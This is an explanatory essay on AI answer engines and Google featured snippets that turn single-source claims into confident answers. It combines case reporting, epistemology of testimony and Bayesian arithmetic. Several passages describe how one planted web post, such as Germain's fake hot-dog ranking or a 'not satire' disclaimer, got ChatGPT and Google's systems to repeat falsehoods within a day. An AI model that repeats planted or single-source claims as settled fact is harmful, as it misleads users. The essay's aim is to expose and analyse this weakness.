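# Risks of AI systems presenting single-source claims as settled answers

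## What does it mean for an AI answer to rest on one source?

An answer engine is a search engine or chat assistant that looks up web pages and replies with a written answer instead of a list of links. ChatGPT and Google's assistant, Gemini, both work this way when they search the web. Many people first encounter the technology through AI Overviews, the answers that Google's AI writes from several pages and shows above the ordinary search results. These answers save users from going through the pages themselves, but users who no longer see the pages lose an easy way to judge how much evidence supports a claim. A paragraph based on one obscure web page can look just like a paragraph that summarises decades of research.

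A single-source answer has a key claim that traces back to one origin, even if the answer cites many pages. A settled answer words its claim as if informed people no longer disputed or doubted it. Many answers that fit only one of these descriptions do no harm, but an answer that fits both is a problem because its wording implies a body of support that does not exist.

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, produced a clear example in February 2026. Lily Ray, who advises companies on how to rank well in search, had told him that a single article on any website could change the answers that ChatGPT and Google gave to everyone else. Germain found this hard to believe, so he tested it. He spent 20 minutes writing a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, he described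 the site as basically a business card. The post was entirely false. It claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked Germain first, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. It listed some invented reporters below him, along with some real ones who had agreed to appear.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were all repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page, and the test cannot show which.

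The answers did little to show readers where the ranking came from. Germain ran the query several times and asked other people to do the same. According to dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes*, Gemini gave no source. The other systems that repeated the ranking linked to Germain's post, but they seldom mentioned that nobody else on the internet had written about the subject. Some answers noted that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the post saying it was not satire, and the systems seemed to take the text more seriously after that, although the only new evidence was Germain's own statement.

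A second invented post, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, also worked. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed Germain for Scientific American, typed the query during the recording and got an AI Overview that listed several officers who had "gained attention" for their routines, including a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami. The only source was one post by one reporter, although "gained attention" suggests an audience and perhaps some press coverage.

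Germain estimated that the hot-dog answer lasted for weeks. Google and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Germain that they were working on the problem and that nobody really asks who the best hot-dog-eating journalist is. The second reply has some force, since an answer can't mislead people if nobody asks for it. Germain responded that sellers already use the same method on questions people do ask. Gizmodo lists several cases Germain found, including a brand of cannabis gummies that got AI answers to describe its products as "free from side effects", and answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts that came straight from the press releases of the companies they recommended.

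Google's spam rules now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in Search. PPC Land (2026) dates this clarification to May 15 and describes it as an application of existing rules. Germain told On Point that he found someone else doing the same thing on the day of the change. A rule against deception also does not cover a web page whose author is honestly mistaken.

### How a page gets into an answer

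A language model can answer many questions from what it learned in training. It could not have learned about a 2026 hot-dog championship that Germain had just invented, so the systems had to search for it. In retrieval, a system searches for pages and passes their text to the language model. Grounding means basing the answer on that text instead of on what the model learned in training. A citation links a passage of the answer to a page.

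Google describes the sequence in its developer documentation. The model first determines whether a search would improve its answer to the user's question. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, processes the results and composes a reply. The reply comes with annotations that give the start and end positions of a stretch of text and link it to the title and address of a web page.

In Google's worked example, the question is who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One sentence of the reply says that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final and cites Al Jazeera. The other says that this was Spain's record fourth title and cites UEFA, the sport's governing body in Europe. A reader sees two sources, but each sentence has only one. The annotations have no field for how many other pages agree or where Al Jazeera and UEFA got their information, so a reader wouldn't learn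 either even if a developer displayed every annotation in full.

### Three ways to rest on one source

Sometimes the search finds only one page on the point. Germain's post was a case of this kind, and Google had met another in May 2024, soon after it launched AI Overviews across the United States. A user asked how many rocks a person should eat. In Germain's retelling, the answer credited geologists at Berkeley with the advice to eat at least one small rock a day. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of that episode, explains that practically nobody had asked the question before and that hardly any web page took it seriously. Google calls this a data void, a search topic on which little or no reliable material exists. There was, however, a satirical piece, and a company that makes geological software had republished it on its website. The AI Overview, in Google's words, "faithfully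 linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". The Berkeley geologists presumably came with the joke, so an answer can name an impressive authority and still have nothing behind it except one page. (Researchers have since recreated the situation on purpose, in controlled tests with planted pages.)

In other cases the search finds several pages, but only one contains the claim the reader cares about. Readers can't tell this from the number of links under an answer. In a Pew Research Center study of searches from March 2025, as PPC Land reports, 88% of Google's AI summaries cited three or more sources and only 1% cited a single one. These figures count links per summary, and a summary usually makes several claims, so any one claim may still rest on a single source.

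Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of On Point, asked Google's AI Mode on air whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy. AI Mode is a chatbot version of Google's search. A list beside the answer included The Washington Post, Wikipedia and the National Constitution Center, but the only link attached to the arguments that the rulings hurt democracy led to an Instagram page. Other pages the system retrieved may have contained the same arguments. An outsider can tell that the answer displayed one source for those arguments, but it is harder to know whether the system had found more.

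Reliance on one source is hardest to detect when several pages carry a claim that they all got from the same place. Two sources are independent when neither copied the other and they share no common origin for the claim, and only an independent source adds corroboration. Pages that repeat a claim just add more links, and this can happen even when they were written to correct it. In 2024 an AI Overview recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, advice that Google traced to discussion forums. When a reporter at The Verge later asked how much glue to use, the answer was the same but, as Fortune (2024) noted, it now cited a Business Insider article about the incident.

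Something similar may have kept Germain at the top of the hot-dog ranking. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article in which she ranked herself first, but the AI answer kept naming Germain. He suspects that his own BBC report helped him, since it repeated the claim to say it was false, and a few blog posts had repeated it too. This is his guess about a single case, and other explanations are possible. If he is right, the correction strengthened the hoax, at least for a time.

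Seeing a claim repeated on many sites can also mislead people at AI companies. *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an advertisement in which a Wisconsin cheese seller asks Gemini to describe Gouda. Gemini's text said that Gouda accounted for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell, thought Gouda was probably the most common single variety in world trade but almost certainly not the most widely eaten. Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, at first defended the figure as "not a hallucination" because Gemini draws on the web and multiple sites carried the number. Google later removed it from the advertisement, and a spokesperson explained that the AI had drawn on "a website that was wrong". Neither explanation establishes whether any of the sites had a basis for the number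 or whether they had copied it from each other, so we can't tell how many independent sources the claim had.

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the feature "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place. This is sensible when the answer came from one odd page, but a user who had checked the Gouda figure on a second website might well have found the same figure there.

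### How this differs from other errors

Dischler's defence was correct on its own terms. "Hallucination" usually refers to invention, a claim that no source contains, and the Gouda figure was on the web. Gizmodo's reporter got something closer to invention when he or she returned to ChatGPT after the hot-dog story broke. ChatGPT had no data, so it listed hypothetical champions, with Kara Swisher first and three other well-known technology journalists behind her. Gizmodo's description suggests that the list was openly hypothetical, which makes it a mild example. Other inventions do real harm, such as Gemini's false report of a criminal accusation against a US senator, which Landymore recalls in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*.

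An answer engine can also misreport a page. Google acknowledged in 2024 that AI Overviews had misinterpreted the language of web pages and presented inaccurate information in a small number of cases. An answer may also cite the wrong page. Germain told Scientific American that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information in the answer. Both faults can occur in the same answer. Landymore describes a Minnesota solar company that sued Google for defamation over an AI Overview that falsely reported that regulators were investigating the firm and included bogus citations.

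A careful reader can catch all of these errors by opening the link and looking for the claim. An invented or miscited claim will not be on the page, though a miscited one may be true and supported elsewhere, and a misreported page will contain something different. The same check is much less effective against a single-source answer. Anyone who followed the link to Germain's website would have found the ranking exactly as ChatGPT had given it. Readers who recognize the problem with a personal website whose owner ranks himself first will be suspicious, but those who check only whether the answer matches its source will be reassured.

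An answer can report its source faithfully and still mislead people about how well established the claim is. "Germain's website ranks Germain first" was true, but "Germain is the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism" was false. An answer engine can turn the first claim into the second by repeating the ranking word for word and leaving out whose ranking it is. ChatGPT gave a far better answer from much the same material when Gizmodo pressed it for real data after the BBC had published Germain's story. It traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" that others had since passed around, and linked to the post and several follow-ups, which had not been available when the post first appeared.

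Germain thinks that the old list of links handled such cases better, because a visitor to his site could see at once that he might be biased. That seems right for a boast on a personal website, but it does not make answer engines worse in general. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines on false narratives and found that the chatbots failed at a lower rate. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if, for example, it repeated a false narrative as true or left a false premise unchallenged, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The two standards are not quite the same, but the result still counts against any assumption that a list of links protects readers by default.

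### When one source does no harm

A single-source answer may be true. The Euro 2024 reply cites only one news report for the result of the final, which is fine because the result is well established. Millions of people watched the match, and any of thousands of other pages would have served as well. Other claims have only one good source. For a shop's opening hours, the shop's own page is more reliable than any number of directories that copied it last year.

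One page can also correct an answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on false claims that were circulating online, including a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair and a miscaptioned Green Party video. On both claims, every model that had first made an error answered correctly after Full Fact published its checks. For claims about Katie Hopkins and about images of a Jewish charity's ambulances, Grok and one Gemini model gave correct answers that referred to Full Fact's articles. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through a developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that most people use. That objection concerns how typical the errors were, but the corrections are still instructive. The chatbots relied on a newly published page from one organisation, much as they had relied on Germain's. The pages differed in who had written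 them and how much checking had gone into them. Those two factors, along with how likely the claim was to begin with, determine how much one report should change a reader's mind.

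## When is one source enough to believe a claim?

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything that one person tells another as true, whether in a courtroom, a reference book or a blog post. Almost all accept that people gain knowledge this way. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning was more common or useful than reasoning from testimony, and called it "even necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker, and the disagreement matters most when only one speaker has made the claim.

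### Must a speaker earn trust?

Hume's followers, known as reductionists, hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that some reductionists want evidence that people in general tend to tell the truth. Critics reply that nobody could gather this evidence, because checking what Alice said often means asking Bill, and checking Bill means asking somebody else. Other reductionists want only a reason to trust this speaker on this occasion, such as a friend's good record on the subject. Such a reason is easier to get, but requiring one seems to imply that a three-year-old isn't justified in believing a parent.

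Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought people could trust what others tell them in much the same way they trust their eyes, without first proving that the source is reliable. On this view, hearers may believe what someone tells them unless they have a reason to doubt it. According to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, Reid thought the tendency to believe is unlimited in children, but people learn to resist it as they grow up.

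It seems reasonable for a traveller in a foreign city to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel, despite having almost no evidence that the stranger is honest. This is a problem for the view that trust requires such evidence. But if trust is the default, a reader who knows nothing against a claim on an anonymous blog may apparently believe that too. Some philosophers take a middle position in which the hearer needs only enough evidence to make trust not irrational, provided that the speaker really is reliable. The belief's justification then depends partly on the speaker's reliability, which the hearer may be unable to check.

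None of these views requires a second source. Reid's followers hold that a lone report is enough until something counts against it, while Hume's hold that it is enough when the hearer has good reasons to trust whoever made it. They disagree about reports whose author is unknown, but that disagreement quickly shrinks once the hearer learns something about the author. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver seems entitled to believe the descriptions, but then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Whether or not the driver was justified before, neither theory justifies the belief now. People who read an AI answer without seeing who wrote the page behind it are in the same position as the driver before looking up.

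### How far one report should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this into a matter of degree. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A source would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1 to 1, or 50%. The source should leave the reader 80% confident only if the claim started at 50%. A claim that started at 1% would reach about 4%, and one that started at 90% would reach 97%. A source that is enough to believe an ordinary claim can therefore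 be far from enough for a strange one.

A second, independent source of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 4 to 1 and raising the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that the second source copies the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise reports independently. If the claim is true, the second source will repeat it with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.98. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.92. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.07, so the second report moves the reader only from 50% to about 52%. It would take 22 such sources, each deciding separately whether to copy, to do the work of one independent report. (Whether readers really discount repetition like this is a question for experiments, and computer scientists have built algorithms that try to do it for them.)

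The ratio also explains why some reports provide no evidence even when they come first. Germain would have ranked himself top of the hot-dog list whether or not he was any good, so the two probabilities were about equal and the ranking should not have changed anyone's opinion of him. Commercial interests can have a milder version of this effect. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may choose to sponsor work on their more promising drugs, so the figures don't prove that their reports were wrong. But if a company's report is likely to be favourable whatever the drug's merits, a favourable one is weak evidence.

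### When the source's reliability is unknown

The example assumed that the reader knew how often the source was right. With an unfamiliar web page, the reader has to judge the claim and the source at the same time. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised a simple model for this. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes the model and compares it with a rival. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The reader starts with some probability that the source is reliable.

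If that probability is 60% and a randomizer asserts the claim half the time, a true claim gets a report with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8, and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. These are the numbers used above, so one report again raises belief in the claim from 20% to 50%. But the reader's trust in the source falls from 60% to 37.5%, because a surprising claim suggests that the source may be a randomizer. If the reader had initially thought the claim more likely than not, the same report would have raised trust. When a second, independent source agrees, belief in the claim rises to 80% and trust in the first source returns to 60%.

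Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that real sources do not choose their claims by coin toss, but they defend the randomizer as a stand-in for a reader's ignorance of how an unreliable source comes to say what it says. Explaining where the initial 60% comes from is harder. They conclude that neither of the models they compare solves this problem, so the mathematics does not settle Hume and Reid's dispute about the starting point.

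Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence when the claim is specific. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses reasoning of the form "too odd not to be true", in which several witnesses make an unlikely story more credible than a likely one. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise picks an answer at random. If a question has 100 equally likely answers, one report from this source raises the probability of the reported answer from 1% to about 60%. On a yes-or-no question, it raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If a second, independent source of the same kind agrees, the specific answer becomes more credible than the yes-or-no answer, at 99.6% compared with 94%. This happens because two sources answering at random would rarely pick the same answer out of 100, but would often agree on yes or no.

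Agreement between reports can add support for a claim only if each report supports the claim on its own. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, describes a family of formal results that philosophers have taken to show this. In the simple model, two sources that are certain to be randomizers each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so multiplying the odds by both ratios leaves them unchanged.

Corroboration also works only if the sources are independent, and sources that haven't copied each other may still rely on the same evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) illustrates this with a murder inquiry. One witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The three statements fit together well, but they prove little if the witnesses agreed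 on a story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. In the second case, the police have one observation and two guesses, even though no witness lied or copied another.

### Do copied opinions ever count?

Goldman considers a novice who sees experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the majority. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers gives the novice no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone does.

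He proves this with the same ratio. Call the guru X, the follower Y and the claim H. When both believe H, the likelihood ratio for X's belief has to be multiplied by a second fraction:

probability that Y believes H, given that X does and H is true ÷ probability that Y believes H, given that X does and H is false

A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the fraction has no effect. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false.

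Y can meet that condition by observing the facts separately, or by looking for flaws in X's reasons and finding none. So a reporter who starts from someone else's story may still corroborate it, provided they would have dropped the story if they had found it false.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain the objection with a weather forecast. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on the prediction, a newcomer has more reason to believe it, even though none of them has looked at a weather map.

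The source in the previous section had a 60% chance of being reliable, and its report brought the probability of a claim to 50%. Suppose a blogger who never checks claims but is choosy about sources repeats 90% of what reliable sources publish and 30% of what randomizers publish. If the claim is true, there is a 75% chance that the source is reliable, which gives the blogger a 75% chance of repeating the claim. If the claim is false, the source must be a randomizer, and the blogger has a 30% chance of repeating it. The blogger's repetition therefore raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 71%.

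Coady is right that some people who merely repeat a claim add evidence for it. But this fits Goldman's formula, because the blogger is more likely to repeat the claim when it is true. The objection changes who counts as a non-discriminating reflector, though a website that republishes everything it finds still does, and it doesn't refute Goldman's proof.

Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with a different argument. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument using a student who cheats in a logic exam. The student sees that Anna has one answer while Beth and Chad have another, then realizes that Chad copied Beth. All three are equally good at logic. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement is worth something if he double-checked Beth's answer or had good grounds for thinking her reliable. If he simply parroted her, his answer is worthless, but Lackey thinks his irrationality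 is enough to explain this, without a special principle about dependence. He would have copied anyone, so in her view he isn't really Beth's equal as a thinker.

Barnett replies that Chad is just as *accurate* as Beth, since he has all her answers, so the two are equals on one reasonable way of comparing thinkers. He then offers a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and she is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people use a different method, based on how a chicken struts, that is also right 90% of the time. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all use the same method and their agreement counts as only one judgment. Barnett concludes that a further opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted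 it with certainty from the first.

That test suits the web because it doesn't require anyone to prove who copied whom. A reader can ask whether a second page would have carried the claim anyway, given the first. For cases where the reader can't tell, Goldman reports a suggestion from another philosopher, John Pollock, that people may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees because people who work in the same field often share an influence. His caution seems the better starting point on the open web, where republishing a page takes almost no effort.

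### What silence is worth

Sometimes the strongest evidence about a single-source claim is that no other source has reported it. In the earlier example, one source raised the reader's confidence in a claim to 50%. If the probability that no other source would report the claim is 0.1 when it is true and 0.9 when it is false, the likelihood ratio for silence is 1/9. The reader's confidence should then drop to 10%, because the silence is stronger evidence than the original report.

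The result depends on the 0.1. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a way to estimate it that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. McGrew was thinking of historians, who often argue that an event can't have happened because some ancient author doesn't mention it. His method multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have written it down after noticing it, and that the record would have survived for us to find. Because these are multiplied, the argument weakens quickly. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

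Silence is even weaker evidence when it is second hand. Milstead examines an argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, that Papias, a second-century bishop, could not have known the gospels of Luke and John because the later church historian Eusebius never mentions that Papias referred to them. The argument depends on six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. Even if each is 0.6, the silence is almost no evidence that Papias didn't know the gospels. Silence on the web depends on a similar chain, since somebody must notice the fact and publish it, and then the search has to find the page.

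The absence of any other coverage was good evidence against the hot-dog championship story. The post named real journalists at well-known outlets as competitors. If the contest had happened, they would surely have known about it, some would probably have written about it, and a search for their names would have found the articles.

An obscure claim, by contrast, may have only one source even if it is true. If a village hall replaced its roof in 1974, the only trace online might be a page by a local historian. Suppose such a claim would go unreported elsewhere with probability 0.95 if true and 0.99 if false. A reader who thought it 50% likely and then found no other reports should lower that estimate only to 49%. Since other pages are unlikely to mention the claim and their absence is weak evidence against it, the reader has to rely almost entirely on the one source and on how plausible the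 claim already was.

A claim can also go uncontradicted because it is too silly to deny. Hardly anybody had written that people should not eat rocks, but that was not evidence either way about whether rocks are good to eat. Searching for reports that support a claim is a separate test from searching for reports that contradict it, and finding nothing can be informative in one test but not the other.

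### Claims that one source can settle

Bovens and Hartmann point out that if a source never asserts false claims, its assertions deserve complete confidence, even if it misses many truths. The bottom of the fraction in the formula is then zero, so the starting odds no longer matter.

Some documents are almost enough on their own because they help make the claim true. An official copy of a statute settles which words the legislature enacted. A shop that lists a kettle at £30 is offering it at £30, even if comparison sites give a different price.

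A source that settles one claim may not settle a related one. The text of a statute doesn't settle how courts have interpreted it, and an official copy may predate an amendment. A firm sets the price of its cannabis gummies, so its website is enough to establish what they cost. But the firm doesn't determine whether they are "free from side effects", so that claim needs a second source even if it appears on the same page as the price.

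### Fixed rules for counting sources

Some institutions have preferred to count sources. In 334 the Roman emperor Constantine ordered judges not to hear the testimony of a lone witness, even one of senatorial rank. Later lawyers shortened this to the maxim *testis unus, testis nullus* ("one witness is no witness"). Journalism's best-known equivalent comes from The Washington Post's coverage of the Watergate scandal in the 1970s, when Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein aimed to have two sources for any serious allegation before printing it.

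A Roman judge with one witness had to disregard the evidence, whereas a reporter with one source can keep looking or print the claim as that person's allegation. But the two rules share a rationale. One person may be lying or mistaken, and a second makes either more likely to be detected. Counting witnesses is also easier than judging their character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes evidence from social psychology that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false, although other researchers dispute it. If judges and editors can't reliably tell which witnesses are trustworthy, they may do better to count witnesses than to trust their instincts.

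But counting sources ignores their quality. If an accusation starts with a 20% probability of being true, a single witness who would make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false raises that to 96%. Two independent witnesses who would each make it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false raise it only to 80%, or to 52% if the second mostly copies the first. Constantine's rule would stop a judge from hearing the single witness, whose evidence is the strongest of the three cases, but would allow the pair in which one mostly copies the other, whose evidence is the weakest.

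A two-witness rule protects offenders who make sure that only one person sees the offense. In medieval and early modern Europe, courts that followed Roman-canon law required two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict in capital cases. When they lacked the witnesses, they often used torture to get a confession. English common law generally allowed a conviction on one credible witness, but the United States Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, to convict someone of treason.

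A second witness does not guarantee independence. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of adultery and the assembly condemns her on their word. Daniel then questions them separately about the tree under which they saw her, and they name different trees. The accusation satisfied a two-witness rule and failed only when Daniel checked whether their accounts matched.

In October 1972, Woodward and Bernstein wrongly reported that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of President Nixon's re-election campaign, had told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, controlled a secret fund. They believed several sources had confirmed the story. Haldeman did control the fund, but Sloan had not told the grand jury, because nobody there had asked him.

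## How often were Google's single-source answer boxes wrong?

Google was answering questions from single web pages long before it had a chatbot. In January 2014 it introduced featured snippets, which are boxes above the other results that show a passage copied from a web page. A snippet normally has one passage and one link, so anyone can see that it came from one page. Researchers have also had years to check snippets for accuracy.

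### How Google picks the passage

An ordinary search result starts with a link and has a short description of the page underneath. A featured snippet puts the description first, sometimes below a callout, a few words in larger type that give the answer. On a smart speaker, Google's assistant names the source and reads the description aloud, and the listener hears no other results.

Google's systems decide whether a page would make a good snippet, and website owners can opt out but can't nominate their own pages, according to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*. Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019), in *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, examined 163,412 Polish-language searches that had produced a snippet. Google took 49% of the snippets from the top-ranked page and 95% from the top five. Wikipedia supplied about 30%. Strzelecki and Rutecka reasoned that answers from such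 trusted pages were very likely to be correct, but they didn't check the answers.

Google holds snippets to a stricter standard than the links below them. It has a snippet-only policy that those on medical, scientific, historical and civic subjects should not contradict expert consensus. Google's automated systems are meant to keep out snippets that break this policy, but Google also relies on users to report the ones that get through.

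### "One True Answer"

In the 2017 Search Engine Land article *Google's "One True Answer" problem*, the journalist Danny Sullivan argued that Google showed great faith in one result by placing it above the rest, and that this result was sometimes terribly wrong.

One of his examples was a snippet that listed several US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan. The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news* describes how it came up in a lecture on the Klan by Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University. A student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman doubted it, but another student looked it up on his phone and announced that Harding and four other presidents had been members. The Outline traced the list to a Nigerian news site, which had republished it from a site called iloveblackpeople.net. The republished article cited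 only the Klan's own website and David Barton, a Christian nationalist writer whom The Outline calls a pseudo-historian. Harding's biographers had found no evidence that he was a member.

In another example, from 2014, Google showed a snippet calling Barack Obama king of the United States. Search Engine Land reported the mistake, and Google then began citing that report as its source for the same claim, which it was still doing in 2017. In 2024, an AI Overview made much the same error about adding glue to pizza.

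Sullivan didn't think Google should abolish snippets altogether. He had once wondered whether his guinea pig could eat grapes and got an immediate answer from Google's speaker. He suggested that Google drop snippets from typed searches, restrict which sites could supply them, and introduce spoken ones with a phrase such as "Here's our best guess". Google replied that it worked quickly to remove snippets that broke its policies once somebody alerted it. Sullivan had already pointed out a weakness in relying on such alerts. People who search for whether Obama is planning a coup may be pleased to read, falsely, that he is, and the people who would object rarely run that search.

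Sullivan later became Google's public liaison for search. In a 2018 post he wrote in that role, Google accepted that it had deserved the criticism and explained that it had given too little weight to pages' authority when answering rare and fringe queries. The post also cited a test by the marketing agency Stone Temple that found snippets and similar formats were 97.4% accurate.

For *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2017* (2017), Perficient asked Google 5,000 questions about everyday facts. Google gave a direct answer to 74.3% of them, and 97.4% of those answers were complete and correct. The standard was demanding, since a joke or a partly correct answer counted as a failure. But the 97.4% figure combines snippets with answers from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, so it doesn't show how accurate snippets were by themselves. The testers also avoided oddball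 questions, the kind that had embarrassed Google.

### Accurate pages, misleading answers

Collecting bad snippets can't show how common they are, and testing easy questions may miss them. Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Searching for Representation*, measured how Google handled the practical question of who represents a given place in the US House of Representatives. Every street address has a single correct answer, which official websites provide.

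To learn how people search for their representatives, Lurie and Mulligan asked 150 online workers to imagine a problem with a Social Security check and find the name of the representative who could help. They turned the workers' searches into templates, such as a county's name followed by "house representative", and filled them in with 146 zip codes, 117 towns and other places, and 36 counties in California. They collected 1,803 pages of results on May 3–5, 2020, and another 1,803 on May 11–13. They expected Google to do relatively well in California, where an independent commission draws the districts and tries to keep communities together.

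The study scored only the top result on each page. A result was "likely to mislead" if it named just one member of Congress from the state, and that person either didn't represent the place or was one of several who did. This test follows the US Federal Trade Commission's approach to deception, which considers whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. A job advertisement didn't count, because anyone could see that the search had failed. A list of several representatives didn't count either, because a reasonable person would keep looking.

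| Top result | Misleading, first round | Misleading, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Featured snippet | 154 of 990 (16%) | 149 of 899 (17%) |
| Any other result | 57 of 813 (7%) | 61 of 904 (7%) |
| All top results | 211 of 1,803 (12%) | 210 of 1,803 (12%) |

Google searches for Los Angeles County's representative often produced a snippet that named only Jimmy Gomez, although the county contained 18 congressional districts. He was the wrong person for most of the county's residents, and congressional offices often ignore messages from people who live outside the district.

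Five districts shared San Diego, but Google favoured Wikipedia's article on the 52nd district and so named Scott Peters. Lurie and Mulligan suspect this was because the article's summary used "San Diego" seven times in one sentence. The summary also said that the district covered only the coastal and central parts of the city, but the snippet left that out.

The researchers found no Wikipedia article that gave the wrong representative. Gomez and Peters did represent parts of those places, and a second source would have confirmed it. Google's error was using a fact about one district to answer a question about a whole county or city. With the Klan snippet, by contrast, Google accurately copied a bad page.

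Lurie and Mulligan recommend that Google rely less on Wikipedia, which supplied 69% of the snippets in the first round and 81% in the second. But their counts give little reason to single it out. Wikipedia snippets were misleading about as often as those from other sites (16% versus 15% in the first round, and 16% versus 17% in the second). Their other proposal, to put a lookup tool at the top of the results, seems more promising. The House already has one that asks for a zip code and, if several districts share it, a street address. But when this tool appeared in Google's results, its description broke off just before the representative's name.

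The gap between snippets and other results is harder to interpret than it looks. Google chose which searches got a snippet, and those may have been the harder ones. Some ordinary results, including the House's tool, gave no name at all and so could not fail the test. But a result without a name at least gives the searcher a reason to click, whereas a snippet with the wrong name may end the search. (Whether people actually believe snippets more readily is a question for experiments.)

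The test may also have been too lenient. When the online workers saw a list of representatives, they often reported the first name on it, which was frequently Nancy Pelosi's. They got no bonus for correct answers, so they may have been careless, but some ordinary users are careless too.

### What a short answer leaves out

Missing information can do more harm when the question is about medicine. In *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks*, Nguyen (2021), a pharmacist at the University of Kansas, compared snippets with medication guides, the patient leaflets that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. For each of ten commonly prescribed drugs, including Xanax, Zoloft and Ambien, Nguyen asked Google six questions, such as how to take it, what to avoid and what side effects to expect. On one day in December 2019, these searches produced 55 snippets,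 and the guides had matching information for 46 of them.

Two pharmacists scored each snippet from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. A 1 meant that less than 25% of the information was accurate or complete, and a 5 meant that all of it was. The averages were 2.40 for accuracy and 1.87 for completeness. Snippets about ingredients did best, averaging 3.38 for accuracy and 3.00 for completeness. Snippets about side effects averaged 1.75 for accuracy, and all of them scored 1 for completeness. Every snippet about how to take a drug scored 1 on both scales.

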